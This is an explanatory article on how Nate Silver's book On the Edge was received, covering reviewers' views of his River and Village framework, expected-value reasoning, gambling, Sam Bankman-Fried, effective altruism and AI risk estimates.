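# How Nate Silver's On the Edge was received: press reviews, effective altruist responses and Silver's replies

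## What does On the Edge say about risk-takers, effective altruism and AI?

Nate Silver's book *On the Edge: The Art of Risking Everything* (2024) is about people who take calculated risks, from poker professionals to the heads of AI companies. Silver is an American election forecaster who founded the website FiveThirtyEight in 2008 and now publishes his forecasts in a newsletter, Silver Bulletin. He played poker for a living from 2004 to 2007.

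Penguin Press published On the Edge in August 2024. The first part, "Gambling", covers poker, sports betting and casinos. A "Halftime" chapter then describes five people who take physical risks, including an astronaut and an explorer, and thirteen habits that Silver finds in successful risk-takers. The second part, "Risk", covers venture capital, then crypto and Sam Bankman-Fried (SBF), the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, whom a jury convicted of fraud. It then turns to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the most effective ways to help others, and to AI. In a closing chapter, numbered 1776, Silver proposes agency, plurality and reciprocity as a replacement for the French national motto.

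Silver tells some of this as his own story. In late 2006 Congress passed a law that cut off payments to online poker sites. Games became scarce, and Silver, who had more or less lost his job, became interested in politics because he wanted the politicians responsible out of office. The book opens in April 2021 at a poker tournament in Florida with 2,482 entrants, almost twice as many as in 2019. Silver took the crowd as a sign that Americans increasingly differed in how much risk they would accept. On the flight home he also realised that poker players were the people he fitted in with.

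### The River and the Village

Silver calls those people the River. The group includes low-stakes poker players, sports bettors, hedge fund managers, startup founders and effective altruists, and Fortune (2024) lists Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen, Bill Ackman and Elon Musk among its members. Silver writes that most "Riverians" are neither rich nor powerful, but that rich and powerful people are more likely than others to be Riverians.

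Riverians share two clusters of traits, the first of which is cognitive. They think analytically. They also think abstractly, by which Silver means that they derive general rules from what they observe. Finally, they "decouple", or separate an idea from its context. For example, a person who dislikes a billionaire can still ask how much good the billionaire's donations do.

The other cluster consists of personality traits. Riverians are competitive, often intensely so, and they are critical, independent-minded and tolerant of risk. Silver counts even cautious gamblers as risk-tolerant, because going against a consensus is not the safest way to run a career. He uses ice cream to distinguish independence from contrarianism, which can look alike from outside. Someone who picks chocolate because it tastes better is independent, while someone who picks it because you picked vanilla is contrarian.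 He described the River more briefly to WBUR, in *Nate Silver talks risk in his new book 'On the Edge'*, as a combination of extreme competitiveness and an analytical approach in the style of *Moneyball*, the film about statistics in baseball.

Among the thirteen habits Silver attributes to successful risk-takers is judging decisions by how they were made, not by how they turned out. Another is what he calls strategic empathy, the ability to see a contest from the opponent's side. Successful risk-takers also have a "raise-or-fold" attitude, a term from poker for situations in which matching the other player's bet is worse than either betting more or giving up the hand. Silver applies this to the COVID-19 pandemic, arguing that New Zealand raised, Sweden folded, and both did better than the many countries that took half-measures.

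Silver also cautions against treating appetite for risk as a single trait. Researchers disagree about whether some people take more risks in general or only in particular parts of life. His favourite example is Ezekiel Emanuel, a doctor on President Biden's COVID advisory board, who avoided eating indoors at restaurants for fear of long COVID but rode a motorcycle.

Silver contrasts the River with the Village, his name for an establishment of government officials, many journalists and some academics. He says quantitative fields such as economics may be an exception. The Village's politics are left of centre and close to the Democratic Party. The Daily Economy's *Village and River at the Poker Table* quotes his description of it as "basically the liberal establishment". Silver sees the two groups as rival elites competing for power and influence, and he thinks the River is winning.

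Riverians and Villagers are in conflict partly because they differ over how to argue. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the relevant passages at length in *Book Review*. (Mowshowitz, a blogger and former sports bettor, has a small stake because Silver interviewed him for the book and did not quote him.) Riverians distrust political parties, which bundle together positions on dozens of unrelated issues, and they think that taking the party's side often replaces analysis. They defend free speech as a cultural norm as well as a legal right. This looks naive to Villagers, who see features of a fascist movement in Donald Trump's Republican Party and believe that the moment calls for moral clarity and unity. Riverians find Villagers "too paternalistic, too neurotic, and too risk-averse". They also disagree about gambling on elections, which Villagers find "cringey and morally suspect", according to the summary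 in National Review's *Nate Silver’s Latest Doesn’t Glitter* (2024).

Interests are also at stake, above all in Silicon Valley. Silver describes turf wars with Washington over regulation, and resentment on both sides dating back to the 2016 election. Technology executives clashed with their employees over politics and blamed the Village for it. Silver treats Google's firing of James Damore, an engineer who had written a memo about women in technology, as a turning point, because people in Silicon Valley were supposed to feel free to voice unpopular and possibly wrong ideas.

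By the time he finished the book, Silver thought the conflict had come into the open. UnHerd's *The men who risk everything* (2024) quotes two of his examples. Hedge fund managers led by Ackman campaigned successfully for the removal of Harvard's president, Claudine Gay, which Silver calls "a symbolic coup" for the River. The New York Times also sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for copyright infringement.

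### Expected value and the 2016 election

Silver thinks expected value (EV) is the idea that most separates the River from everyone else. EV is the average result of a choice, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose a player wins $4 when a coin lands heads and loses $2 when it lands tails. Half of $4 minus half of $2 is $1, so the player gains an average of $1 per toss and should keep playing, even if the next toss loses.

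A bet on the likely loser can be a good one if the price is low enough. On the eve of the 2016 presidential election, Silver's forecast gave Trump a 29% chance of winning and Hillary Clinton 71%, while betting markets put Trump at about 17%. At those odds, a contract that paid $100 if Trump won cost about $17. A buyer who believed Silver's forecast would value the contract at $29 (29% of $100) and expect to gain about $12 on average, despite losing the $17 about seven times in ten.

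The Point's *The bookmaker* works through the same case at odds of five to one, where a bettor stakes $100 to win $500. If Trump's chance is 29%, the expected profit is $74. If it is 2%, the expected loss is $88. Two people who both think Clinton is the favourite can therefore disagree about whether to take the bet. The $74 is an average over wins and losses. Michael Rosen blurs this in the Washington Examiner's *Nate Silver’s risky business* when he reports that people who followed Silver earned a 74% return, since those who took five to one on Trump made five times their stake.

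Trump won, and many people in the Village blamed Silver for a bad forecast. Some of them had read the 71% chance he gave Clinton as a commanding lead in the polls. Readers in the River thanked him, because they had learned from his forecast that the market was underpricing Trump's chances. Silver writes that the election "served as a litmus test" for which people in his life belonged to the tribe.

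The gambling chapters use the same reasoning. In one poker hand, the professional Tom Dwan has to decide whether to call a bet by an opponent named Wesley. Dwan stands to win three times what the call would cost him, so calling is correct if Wesley is bluffing at least 25% of the time. Silver suggests that Dwan's sense of Wesley's state of mind might have raised his estimate from 20% to 24%, and that physical signs, such as how quickly Wesley put his chips in, might have raised it to 29%, enough to justify calling. Silver tells readers who find this way of thinking alien that "your application to the River has been declined".

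Venture capital follows the same logic with longer odds. Peter McCluskey, an investor who took part in a forecasting tournament that Silver describes, gives the numbers in *Book review*. The best firms break even or better on only about half of their investments. They depend on the roughly one in ten that return at least ten times the money. If the stakes are equal, those alone pay back everything the firm invested. However, Silver finds more groupthink in Silicon Valley than its reputation suggests, worries that it disfavours women and minorities, and fears that venture capital is becoming the kind of incumbent institution it set out to disrupt.

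### Effective altruism

Silver includes effective altruists in the River because they too try to put numbers on things that are hard to quantify. He also includes the rationalists, the community around the website LessWrong and related blogs, whose members care about reasoning well and about risks from AI. The two groups overlap, and Silver traces both to small networks in Oxford, in the San Francisco Bay Area and online, but he thinks they are less alike than outsiders assume.

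Silver illustrates his sympathy for the way effective altruists and rationalists reason with the story of Dakota, a dog that ran into the New York subway shortly before rush hour. The transit authority had to choose between shutting down the F train, one of the city's busiest commuter lines, and risking the dog's life. It stopped the trains. Either choice implies some value for a dog's life relative to the time of thousands of commuters, one of whom might be on the way to an emergency. Societies make such trade-offs anyway, and effective altruists and rationalists at least do the calculation openly.

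Silver also admires effective altruists' generosity. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that gives career advice, he said that effective altruists really are altruistic in most cases. He guessed that money spent on malaria nets in Africa does something like 100,000 times as much good as a gift to Harvard's endowment.

Yet Silver does not call himself an effective altruist, mainly because of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, with everyone's counted equally. He resists the equal counting. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work helped inspire the movement, argues that we have the same duty to a child dying far away as to one drowning in front of us. Silver answers with a thought experiment in which someone offers to painlessly kill the ten people who matter most to you in exchange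 for saving eleven random strangers. A strict utilitarian would have to accept, but Silver expects most readers to refuse.

Silver also worries about trust within effective altruism. He quotes a remark, which he recalled coming from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, that in 2022, the year FTX collapsed, the movement "felt like the world's biggest trust bubble". Silver ties this to game theory, the study of how people choose when each must take account of what the others will do. He argues that in a competitive world, people who spend their resources on strangers and get nothing back tend to lose ground to people who look after their own group, and that a movement that extends trust freely will eventually attract someone who exploits it. The obvious example is SBF, a major funder of effective altruism who was willing to stake everything on a favourable bet. Silver told Wiblin that poker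 players learn a healthy distrust because they have money at risk and find out quickly when they are wrong. Charitable donors don't get that feedback, so they may learn less about the limits of their models.

Silver complains more mildly about effective altruists' attention to their image. He portrays them as reserved, well spoken and concerned with public relations, whereas rationalists say what they think and accept that it will offend people. He told Wiblin that he would like effective altruists to become somewhat more like rationalists, because saying something unpopular can itself be an act of altruism. Their attention to image also didn't always work. Silver mentions both a lavish dinner that SBF hosted for donors and the criticism that the movement asks its members to live too austerely.

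### AI

Silver discusses AI partly by comparing SBF with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was on the rise in late 2022 as SBF's companies were collapsing. When Silver interviewed him that summer, Altman reasoned in terms of expected value. He thought the risk that AI might go catastrophically wrong was worth taking because AI might also end global poverty and lengthen human lives. Silver thinks Altman weighs such bets far better than SBF did.

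Besides Altman, Silver spoke to people who are much more worried about AI, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. He took Yudkowsky's arguments seriously but found him too much of a "hedgehog", a thinker who sees everything through one big idea. Silver prefers to consider a range of less certain models, such as those of the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, and he asks readers to place AI on a "Technological Richter Scale", which measures how much inventions change the world. He also criticises people in the Village for ignoring what he calls a scientific consensus that AI is risky.

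As Mowshowitz summarises it, Silver's own position is that the danger AI poses to human existence is real and important for anyone who expects AI to keep advancing, but that simply choosing not to proceed is not an acceptable option for humanity at this time. Silver spends a good deal of space on the second point, particularly the danger of technological stagnation. If progress in AI would relieve poverty and disease, halting it would also do harm, which should be weighed along with the risk of disaster.

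People in these circles express that risk as a "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The term is loosely defined, so two people who give the same number may have different catastrophes in mind. Wiblin put Silver's figure at 2–20%, and Silver did not dispute it. Even a 2% chance is hard to reconcile with Rosen's statement that Silver "methodically disassembles" the predictions of doom. Wiblin then asked whether Silver would put more or less money into work on AI risk than effective altruists do now. "Probably more", Silver said, though he would want teams with a wider range of backgrounds because he worried about groupthink there as well.

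## How did reviewers judge the book and its division into River and Village?

Most reviewers enjoyed at least part of On the Edge, usually the part about gambling. The Associated Press reviewer found Silver's argument that people are generally too risk-averse compelling, but thought Silver tended to belabour poker. UnHerd's reviewer read it as a book about "the way we live now", the kind Trollope might have written after a life of gambling and Reddit. Mowshowitz, who has inside knowledge of sports betting, found no mistakes in the gambling chapters. He trusted the Silicon Valley material less because he thinks Silver believed too much of the story that insiders tell outsiders.

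The New York Times review by Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, is darker than the publisher's advertising suggests. Penguin Random House accurately quotes him calling the book "engaging and entertaining" and "a glimpse of the economy of the future". But Wu (2024), in *Nate Silver's odds for the future*, also calls the book's vision of capitalism's future unsympathetic and quotes Silver's warning that the economy might become "even more casino-like". He ends by comparing many of us to addicts at Las Vegas slot machines, who think they can win even though they lose more the longer they play. Wu agrees with Silver that the future belongs to people who can afford to take risks, but he doesn't like it.

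### One book or several?

The most common complaint was that the book is disjointed. In National Review, Greg Fournier called it a few "half-baked ideas cobbled together under deadline pressure". There is some evidence for this in the acknowledgements, where Silver explains that he took three ideas to his editor (gambling, game theory and AI) and ended up putting all of them into one book, after more than one deadline extension. The Daily Economy's *Poker is Fun, AI is Intimidating* called the book a "fascinating, ill-constructed mess" that an experienced editor would have split in two.

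Charles Fain Lehman's review in the Washington Free Beacon, *Taking a Risk With Nate Silver* (2024), was kinder. He found the stories somewhat disjointed and the chapter numbering "too cute by half" (chapter 13 follows chapter 4), but he thought the basic concept made sense and described something real.

Reviewers split over the thirteen habits of successful risk-takers. The Associated Press reviewer thought this might be the most interesting chapter, Fournier would have cut it, and the reviewers in The Point found the habits "incredibly banal". Jim Lynch, a retired chief actuary, tested the list in Actuarial Review's *Bros Behaving Badly* by replacing Silver's risk-takers with "actors". The list worked just as well with lines such as "Successful actors are prepared" and "Successful actors have courage". If the habits fit anyone who succeeds, they aren't evidence that taking risks made these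 people successful. To show that, Silver would have needed to compare them with people who took similar risks and failed.

A more serious version of the complaint is that poker is a poor guide to the book's later subjects. The Daily Economy's reviewer points out that professional poker players make money through constrained moves that keep them in the game, whereas AI companies, according to their critics, are risking everything. Lynch explains the difference in an actuary's terms. Anyone who relies on a model faces the risk of a wrong model, wrong numbers in it, and ordinary bad luck. Poker has a 52-card deck and well-known odds, so only bad luck is left, and good players handle that by betting more when the odds are good. Lynch calls this managing risk and notes that insurers have done it for centuries.

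Expected value alone doesn't capture this difference. A reviewer for the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* compared SBF's trades to a coin toss that wipes him out on one side and doubles his money plus a dollar on the other. The average gain is fifty cents, so someone who looks only at expected value should accept, but after ten tosses they would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of having any money left. Lynch criticizes people like SBF for harping on expected value and ignoring the probability of ruin. He grants that Silver makes a good case that this way of thinking "can run amok".

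The Daily Economy also ran a friendlier review. The reviewer found it strange to bring poker into moral philosophy and AI but thought economists had little basis for objecting, since John von Neumann had helped found game theory in 1944 by treating human interactions as games. This supports Silver's use of games as models but doesn't address Lynch's objection that the odds outside the card room are mostly unknown.

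### Who pays for the bets?

Dave Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, made the most sustained moral objection. He began with an 83-post thread on Bluesky and condensed it into a review for Foreign Policy, *‘On the Edge’ Puts Its Bets in the Wrong Places* (2024). He says the book lacks "any notion of systemic risk", by which he means the consequences of the gambling for everyone else.

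Karpf argues that Silver celebrates the gambling economy and treats its winners as models to learn from, and he asks what society gets from that economy. He concedes that the stock market may also be a form of gambling, but says its prices show everyone what investors think a company is worth, whereas a basketball betting line has no such use. Sharp bettors may know whether the Washington Wizards should be 7.5-point or 8-point underdogs, but that improves neither the play nor the fans' enjoyment. If the benefit is close to zero, any serious harm outweighs it, so Karpf concludes that Silver is cheering on something that people ought to be "criticizing and shutting down". He had argued against legal gambling before the book came out.

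As evidence of harm, Lehman cites research finding that legalising sports betting increased bankruptcies and loan delinquency and reduced investment, with the worst effects on poor households that were already overdrawing their accounts. The Point's reviewers add that about 2.5 million American adults have a gambling addiction. Most of this harm falls on the people who placed the bets, though some also falls on their families and creditors.

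Silver reports gamblers' losses but doesn't ask Karpf's question about whether the industry is worth them. Mowshowitz quotes the book's figures for 2022, when Americans lost around $60 billion at licensed casinos and gambling sites, an estimated $40 billion in unlicensed gambling and about $30 billion in state lotteries. He calculates that this is roughly $500 per adult, very unevenly spread. Silver also writes that poor people buy a disproportionate share of lottery tickets, and he interviewed Natasha Schüll, an anthropologist who found that slot machine enthusiasts know they will lose and play in order to keep playing. However, The Point's reviewers say he then concludes that the problem lies with the addicts.

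Karpf's phrase is too sweeping for the rest of the book. FTX's customers, from whom SBF stole $8 billion, are a clear case of people paying for someone else's bet, and Silver spends three chapters on that story and another on the possibility that AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives. The Point's reviewers object that he faults SBF mostly on technical grounds, as though better calculations might have prevented the fraud. Wu similarly noticed that Silver seems to find SBF's irrationality "almost as unforgivable" as the theft. But Silver was not lenient. In a passage Fournier quotes, he compares SBF's excuses to those of a pilot who says the plane would have been fine if he hadn't drunk three bottles of whiskey and punched his copilot.

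The Point's reviewers also attack the idea of treating life as a series of bets. They trace it to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, twentieth-century mathematicians who proposed measuring a person's uncertainty by the bets they would accept. The reviewers say that betting in that tradition is a metaphor for everyday reasoning, and that Silver turns it into advice. They also doubt that putting numbers on a question settles it. Silver credits the economist Emily Oster with getting more right about COVID than others because she weighed risks against benefits, but other well-known economists weighed them too and favoured strict lockdowns.

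They mainly argue that bettors take the risks and casinos collect the money, so the "ultimate Riverians" are casino owners, who on this account take no risk at all. Silver's own experience partly supports this. Lynch reports that Silver bet $1,809,006 on professional basketball in the 2022–23 season and finished $5,242 ahead, a return of 0.3%. Lynch thinks this understates Silver's return, because much of the $1.8 million was winnings he had bet again. He guesses that Silver needed about $130,000 of capital, which would make the return 4% in seven months. That is respectable for a hobby, but the profit was still small, and Silver describes how sportsbooks limit the bets of customers who keep winning.

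Silver writes that after the 2006 law inexperienced players stayed away and poker games became much harder to beat. Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, takes this to mean that Silver's living had depended on a supply of "suckers", and that Silver resents a congressman for protecting them.

### Who is neither River nor Village?

Many reviewers noted that few people fit either group. The Point's reviewers found no place for autoworkers, librarians and farmers, and Lynch found none for Republican insurance agents. Readers of Silver's newsletter asked about medicine, retail and teaching, and another replied that Silver probably never meant the categories to cover everyone.

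That reader was right, since Silver told the journalist Walt Hickey when the book came out that both of his rival elites were "the one percent". This excludes librarians, but it helps less with Fournier's examples, the Republican politicians J. D. Vance, Mitch McConnell and Ron DeSantis. They are as elite as anyone in the Village but would reject its politics, and Fournier thinks they clearly don't belong in the River. The Republicans who passed the law against online poker are hard to place for the same reasons. One newsletter reader got the impression from Silver's appearance on Ezra Klein's podcast that the Village includes mainstream Republicans "in some sense", which is hard to reconcile with the book's description of its politics as distinctly left of centre.

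Mowshowitz's solution is to add groups. He calls populists who hate the Village "the Wilderness". They also find the River alien, since they distrust markets and don't think in probabilities. Another reviewer, whom he cites, proposes "the Fort" for the institutional right, which includes Senator Ted Cruz and Justice Samuel Alito. Mowshowitz accepts the Fort but insists that it is separate from the Wilderness. He calls everyone else, which is most of the country, "the People".

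These additions also change the book's story. Silver describes a contest between River and Village, but according to Mowshowitz the two used to be natural allies, and the Village now sees its main fight as the one against the Wilderness and the River as a secondary concern. He says the Village demands that everyone take its side and casts out those who won't, some of whom end up in the Wilderness and stop thinking like Riverians.

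DeLong doubts that the division describes real groups. He thinks the River is simply everything that is "Not-The-Village", and that the Village "is not really a thing either". He has a stake, since he is a Villager by Silver's criteria (an academic, a Democrat and left of centre) and cheerfully calls himself a "subchief". But he laughs at the idea that he isn't quantitative, and says that whether he is too risk-averse depends on the calculations. Silver allows that economics may be an exception, which makes DeLong an imperfect test case, but he still shows that a person can share the Village's politics without the habits of mind Silver attributes to it.

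Silver says in an endnote that he came up with the name "the Village" himself. But The Point's reviewers trace it to Eric Alterman, a columnist at The Nation, and to the progressive blogs of the Bush years, where it was an insult for centrist Washington insiders. Silver was blogging about elections on one of those sites, Daily Kos, in 2008.

### Is the River one group?

Silver defines the River by a way of thinking and a set of personality traits, but the two don't always go together. A reader of his newsletter gave the examples of competitive people who rely on charisma, such as salespeople, and analytical people who would rather cooperate and avoid large risks.

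Trump is one of the charismatic competitors, and Silver keeps him out of the River despite his appetite for risk because he has shown little capacity for "abstract, analytical reasoning". Mowshowitz agrees. Silver seems to apply this criterion more loosely to the people in the "Halftime" chapter. He concedes that they may not be "quantitative per se" but calls them rigorous thinkers and says they are "definitely not part of the Village". One of them is Katalin Karikó, a scientist whose Nobel Prize-winning research led to the mRNA vaccines, although Silver assigns parts of academia to the Village. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, she talks about working under pressure and sleeping at the office, which sounds more like persistence than weighing a bet.

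Mowshowitz thinks Elon Musk has left the River, and gives him as the example of a Riverian lost to the Wilderness. Silver still treats Musk as a member who is playing badly, and told 80,000 Hours that Musk and Thiel may suffer from "winners' tilt", in which a gambler loses judgement after a run of successful bets, especially bets that prove other people wrong. After the 2024 election, Silver's Pushkin podcast discussed the influence of "Riverians like Elon Musk" on the Trump administration. If Musk remains a Riverian however he reasons, the label describes a temperament or a career more than a way of thinking.

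Effective altruists present a different difficulty because they reason like gamblers but don't get a gambler's quick feedback. Lynch argues that expected value works for poker but is "creakier" for charity, where it is hard to say what the term should mean. Silver again contrasted trusting effective altruists with wary poker players in *Nate Silver on Life's Mixed Strategies* (2025), a July interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler. He also said that economics predicts behaviour fairly well when people have repeated trials, good feedback and an incentive to get things right. Those conditions hold at a poker table, but mostly don't for someone trying to prevent a catastrophe that happens at most once.

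The book's more sympathetic readers kept the terms despite these criticisms. Mowshowitz says that every book of this kind needs a "fake framework" to tie its chapters together, but he is convinced that the River is real. McCluskey considers the categories loose and thinks nobody should try to make them rigorous. In *The Village and the River*, the political writer Richard Hanania (2024) describes the Village as conformist and risk-averse but "somewhat responsible", and the River as more megalomaniacal and more likely either to achieve great things or to destroy the world. This works as a description of two temperaments, but it doesn't support a claim about which group is winning, because that requires first deciding who is in each group.

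### What Silver said afterwards

Penguin Books published the paperback in August 2025 with a new preface. Silver told Cowen in an interview that he had written the preface around February and March, when Musk had a lot of influence in the White House and new tariffs were coming in, and that it gives a higher p(doom) than the book does. He also said that Musk seems to have a problem with surrounding himself with yes-men. Silver didn't reply in the interview to Karpf or to the objections to River and Village, and Cowen, who had called the book "absolute fun on every page", didn't press him on them.

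Silver hasn't disowned the book's structure either. In September 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*, he called On the Edge the best work he had done. He also described a use for betting markets that bears on Karpf's question. Before he publishes an article, he checks Polymarket, a site where people bet on news events, to see whether anything important has just happened. That is a real benefit of political betting, but it doesn't show that betting on the Wizards' point spread is useful. The Point's reviewers had accused him of a conflict of interest because he works for Polymarket, and he disclosed this to ChinaTalk unprompted. He also admitted that living this way means always checking email, phone and Twitter, which is close to the "constant refreshing of the odds" that The Point's reviewers had called neurosis.

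The Cato Institute's reviewer, writing in the summer of 2025, called the book "very much a product of the period 2021–2024", thought its topics might not be relevant in a few years, and asked whether anyone in 2030 would remember SBF. The reviewer may well be right about SBF. Mowshowitz had mostly skipped the SBF chapters in 2024 because he thought there was little to add after *Going Infinite*, Michael Lewis's book about him. But the reviewer's list of topics also included large language models and existential risk, and by then Silver was more worried about AI than when he wrote the book.

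## Did the book describe effective altruism accurately?

Reviewers who knew the people in the book found few serious factual mistakes. McCluskey, who usually counts himself an effective altruist, calls it "at least 95% correct". This is a rough estimate, because he normally does some research to check a book like this but here relied partly on his own experience. The mistakes he noticed involve things only insiders would know, and he doesn't blame Silver for missing them.

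McCluskey disputes Silver's account of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters and experts debated the chances of various catastrophes. Silver writes that participants who disagreed about AI "really didn't get along". McCluskey took part and got along well with the people he disagreed with. He can't tell whether Silver misunderstood or whether Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who helped run the tournament, was mistaken. Other participants may have had a worse time than McCluskey did.

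Mowshowitz spotted no mistakes in the gambling chapters. He mentions that a reviewer, Drayton, found a number of "elementary" mistakes in other areas. Mowshowitz agrees that Silver makes some errors outside his own field, but thinks none of them is central.

He was less happy with the discussion of AI risk and of the effective altruists and rationalists who worry about it. He thought Silver had picked excellent people to talk to, among them Habryka and the blogger Scott Alexander, and had made a real attempt to understand the subject as an outsider, but the result still disappointed him. Like most complaints from people close to the movement, his is less about facts than about which people and ideas Silver took to represent it.

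### How utilitarian is effective altruism?

McCluskey admits he is too selfish to give the utilitarian answer to Silver's thought experiment about killing the ten people closest to you to save eleven strangers. But he sees a big difference between being altruistic with 10% of his income and being altruistic in every decision.

The thought experiment is a poor test of what effective altruists ask of people. In Singer's example of the drowning child, you give up something small and someone else gains a great deal, whereas Silver asks you to give up the ten people you love most for a net gain of one life. His example also involves killing. Many people would refuse to kill ten strangers to save eleven others, so refusing doesn't necessarily show partiality. A fire in which you can rescue either your ten loved ones or eleven strangers would be a better test. Most people would probably still rescue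 their loved ones, so Silver is likely right that few of us are strictly impartial, but they could still think they should pay for malaria nets.

McCluskey also says Silver makes the movement look more utilitarian than it is in practice. He says committed utilitarians such as Singer influenced its beginnings but have mostly stuck to philosophical writing, while the people who decide where to donate and which charities to start mostly reject pure utilitarianism. They lean towards a "moral parliament", in which someone who is unsure which ethical theory is right gives each of them some weight in the decision. Silver prefers this approach too. McCluskey concludes that the main reason he calls himself an effective altruist and Silver doesn't is that they are looking at different parts of the movement.

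Wiblin, who was involved in effective altruism early on, made a similar point in the 80,000 Hours interview. He had thought of the movement as an attempt to keep the good part of utilitarianism, the idea that it's nice to help people when they gain a lot and you give up little. It could drop the unpleasant commitments and add a rule against stealing. Silver agreed in principle, but thought the existing movement had more of Singer's utilitarianism than he would want to accept.

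Wiblin roughly estimated that half of the giving that effective altruism inspires goes to global health and wellbeing, and the other half to everything else, including AI and new pandemics. Neither he nor McCluskey counts how many effective altruists hold each view. People who aren't utilitarians can also think that preventing malaria is a good use of money. The half that goes to other causes fits Silver's description better, since part of the case for it depends on how much people who don't exist yet should count. Silver preferred not to take a position on whether adding more people to the future is good.

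Silver is also more of a utilitarian than his thought experiment suggests. He told Wiblin that governments should do more cost-benefit analysis, as long as they respect individual rights. His example was COVID vaccination. Britain started with the oldest people, who were the most likely to die, and worked down by age. The United States tried to balance several aims with a complicated scheme that Silver thought made little sense.

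Silver said he was almost ready to endorse rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow whichever general rules would have the best consequences. Wiblin raised a standard objection: if a rule can be as specific as you like, you can write one for exactly the situation you are in, which amounts to judging each act separately. But he thought rule utilitarianism was much the better version of utilitarianism to promote in practice. By this point they agreed almost entirely about what the movement should believe, but disagreed about how much Singer's ideas still influence it.

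Silver also complained about false precision. He said people begin by calling an estimate a guess and later become too committed to it. His example was an attempt to value animals by their number of neurons, which would make an elephant worth more than a person. He thought the idea might have come from Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement.

Later in the interview, Silver himself misstated an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord. He said Ord gave civilisation a one in six chance of destroying itself every decade, but Ord's estimate was one in six for the whole of the next century. At one in six per decade, civilisation would have only about a 16% chance of getting through a century.

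### Was Sam Bankman-Fried typical?

SBF told Tyler Cowen that he would accept a 50% chance of blowing up the world for a 50% chance of making it slightly more than twice as good, and that he would keep taking the bet. If "slightly more than twice" means 2.04 times, each round multiplies the world's expected value by 1.02, and ten rounds raise it by about 22%. But the world's chance of surviving all ten rounds is 1 in 1,024, the same as in the Cato Institute reviewer's coin toss. The entire gain comes from the case in which the world survives and ends up about 1,250 times as good.

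Gamblers' standard way to avoid this is the Kelly criterion, a formula for sizing bets. As *Uncertainty is unpleasant and we work hard to talk it away* (2024) points out in discussing Silver's book, the formula makes the best stake proportional to the bettor's total resources. For a bet that pays 1.04 times the stake half the time, it gives 0.5 − 0.5/1.04, or about 2% of the bettor's money. SBF's version stakes everything every round. Silver told Wiblin that the rational aim is to maximise your expected return while keeping the risk of ruin very low. By that standard, even Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter was fairly safe for Musk, because he could afford to lose the money.

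Wiblin hadn't believed that SBF meant it, because people with a background in philosophy say this kind of thing in seminars and almost none of them would act on it. He also thought it made no sense for SBF to risk ruin to get a trillion dollars, given what SBF said he cared about. A billion dollars would pay for much of the useful work on a niche cause like AI risk, and someone with ten billion would struggle to find anything else to fund.

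Silver, who interviewed SBF five or six times before, during and after the bankruptcy, thought he was fairly serious. SBF consistently told him that anyone who doesn't risk destroying themselves isn't maximising expected value. SBF also claimed that extra money never became less useful to him, because he meant to give it away or had ambitions as large as buying the presidency. This answers Wiblin's question about motive, although Wiblin called the view crazy.

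In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, SBF compares risk to air travel and says that someone who never misses a flight is spending too much time in airports. This alarmed Silver. Risking a missed flight makes sense because the consequences are usually tolerable, but SBF was applying the same reasoning to consequences that weren't. Mowshowitz adds that nobody would say "if you are still alive you are not doing enough skydiving".

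The interviews are good evidence that SBF held this view, but weaker evidence that it explains what he did. Silver himself speculated to Wiblin that SBF might have been playing a character and forgotten that he was. He also called SBF a "pretty bad EV maximiser". SBF insisted on testifying at his trial, which Silver thought had probably added 10 or 15 years to his sentence. Before the trial, Silver had asked him whether he would accept a hypothetical plea deal of two years in prison, and SBF said he would have to think about it. According to Fortune, Silver was shocked to realise that SBF imagined FTX restarting with himself in a central role.

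Silver classifies SBF as aware of the risks but bad at handling them, which McCluskey finds too simple. McCluskey thinks SBF was mostly competent, but that early success made him extremely overconfident and unable to see that he might be making mistakes. If so, SBF thought he was taking a much better bet than the one he described to Cowen.

Expected value may also have had little to do with SBF's fraud. Wiblin suggested that SBF had bad values, since a decent person's calculation would have counted heavily against stealing. Silver wondered whether SBF had an urge to self-destruct. Tara Mac Aulay, who co-founded SBF's trading firm Alameda and later quit, had told Silver that SBF said prison didn't seem so bad because he couldn't feel pleasure.

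None of this makes SBF a typical effective altruist, and Mowshowitz worried that the book presents him as more central to the movement than he was. Silver in effect answered that the movement was small and SBF was a big part of it. He told Wiblin that you could trace most of its intellectual history, and that of the rationalists, through 10 or 12 people. He also rejected the defence, which he attributed to Scott Alexander among others, that nobody could have foreseen a once-in-a-generation fraud. Silver thought SBF had given plenty of signs in his main activities, not just in some hidden, unrelated vice, and cited what SBF told Cowen and the unhappiness of former colleagues at Alameda.

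This is partly hindsight. McCluskey notes that Silver saw some signs that FTX might collapse but none that SBF was committing crimes. But McCluskey thinks effective altruists missed one warning, when SBF spent millions of dollars supporting Carrick Flynn's campaign for Congress. Silver blames the spending for Flynn's defeat because it looked weird and annoyed people. The spending was a reason to doubt SBF's judgement, though not necessarily his honesty.

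Mowshowitz and Silver can both be right, because SBF was an important donor to effective altruism but his thinking was not typical of its members. Habryka's remark about the "trust bubble" concerns how other effective altruists behaved. They could find SBF's bet absurd and still take his money without asking enough questions. When Wiblin asked whether they had since become distrustful enough, Silver said they might have it about right but probably still trusted one another a little too much.

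### Does altruism lose out in game theory?

Silver also argues that impartial altruism can't last in a competitive world. A simple game illustrates his reasoning. Two people each choose whether to help the other or keep what they have. When one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other person gains 3. The first number in each cell is your result and the second is the other person's.

| | They help | They keep |
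|---|---|---|
| **You help** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **You keep** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other person does, you do better by keeping, since 3 is more than 2 and 0 is more than −1. The same is true for them, so two self-interested players both keep and get nothing, although both would have done better by helping. In a large group where people meet at random, those who keep always end up 1 ahead of those who help. If the people who do better grow in number or influence, the helpers eventually disappear.

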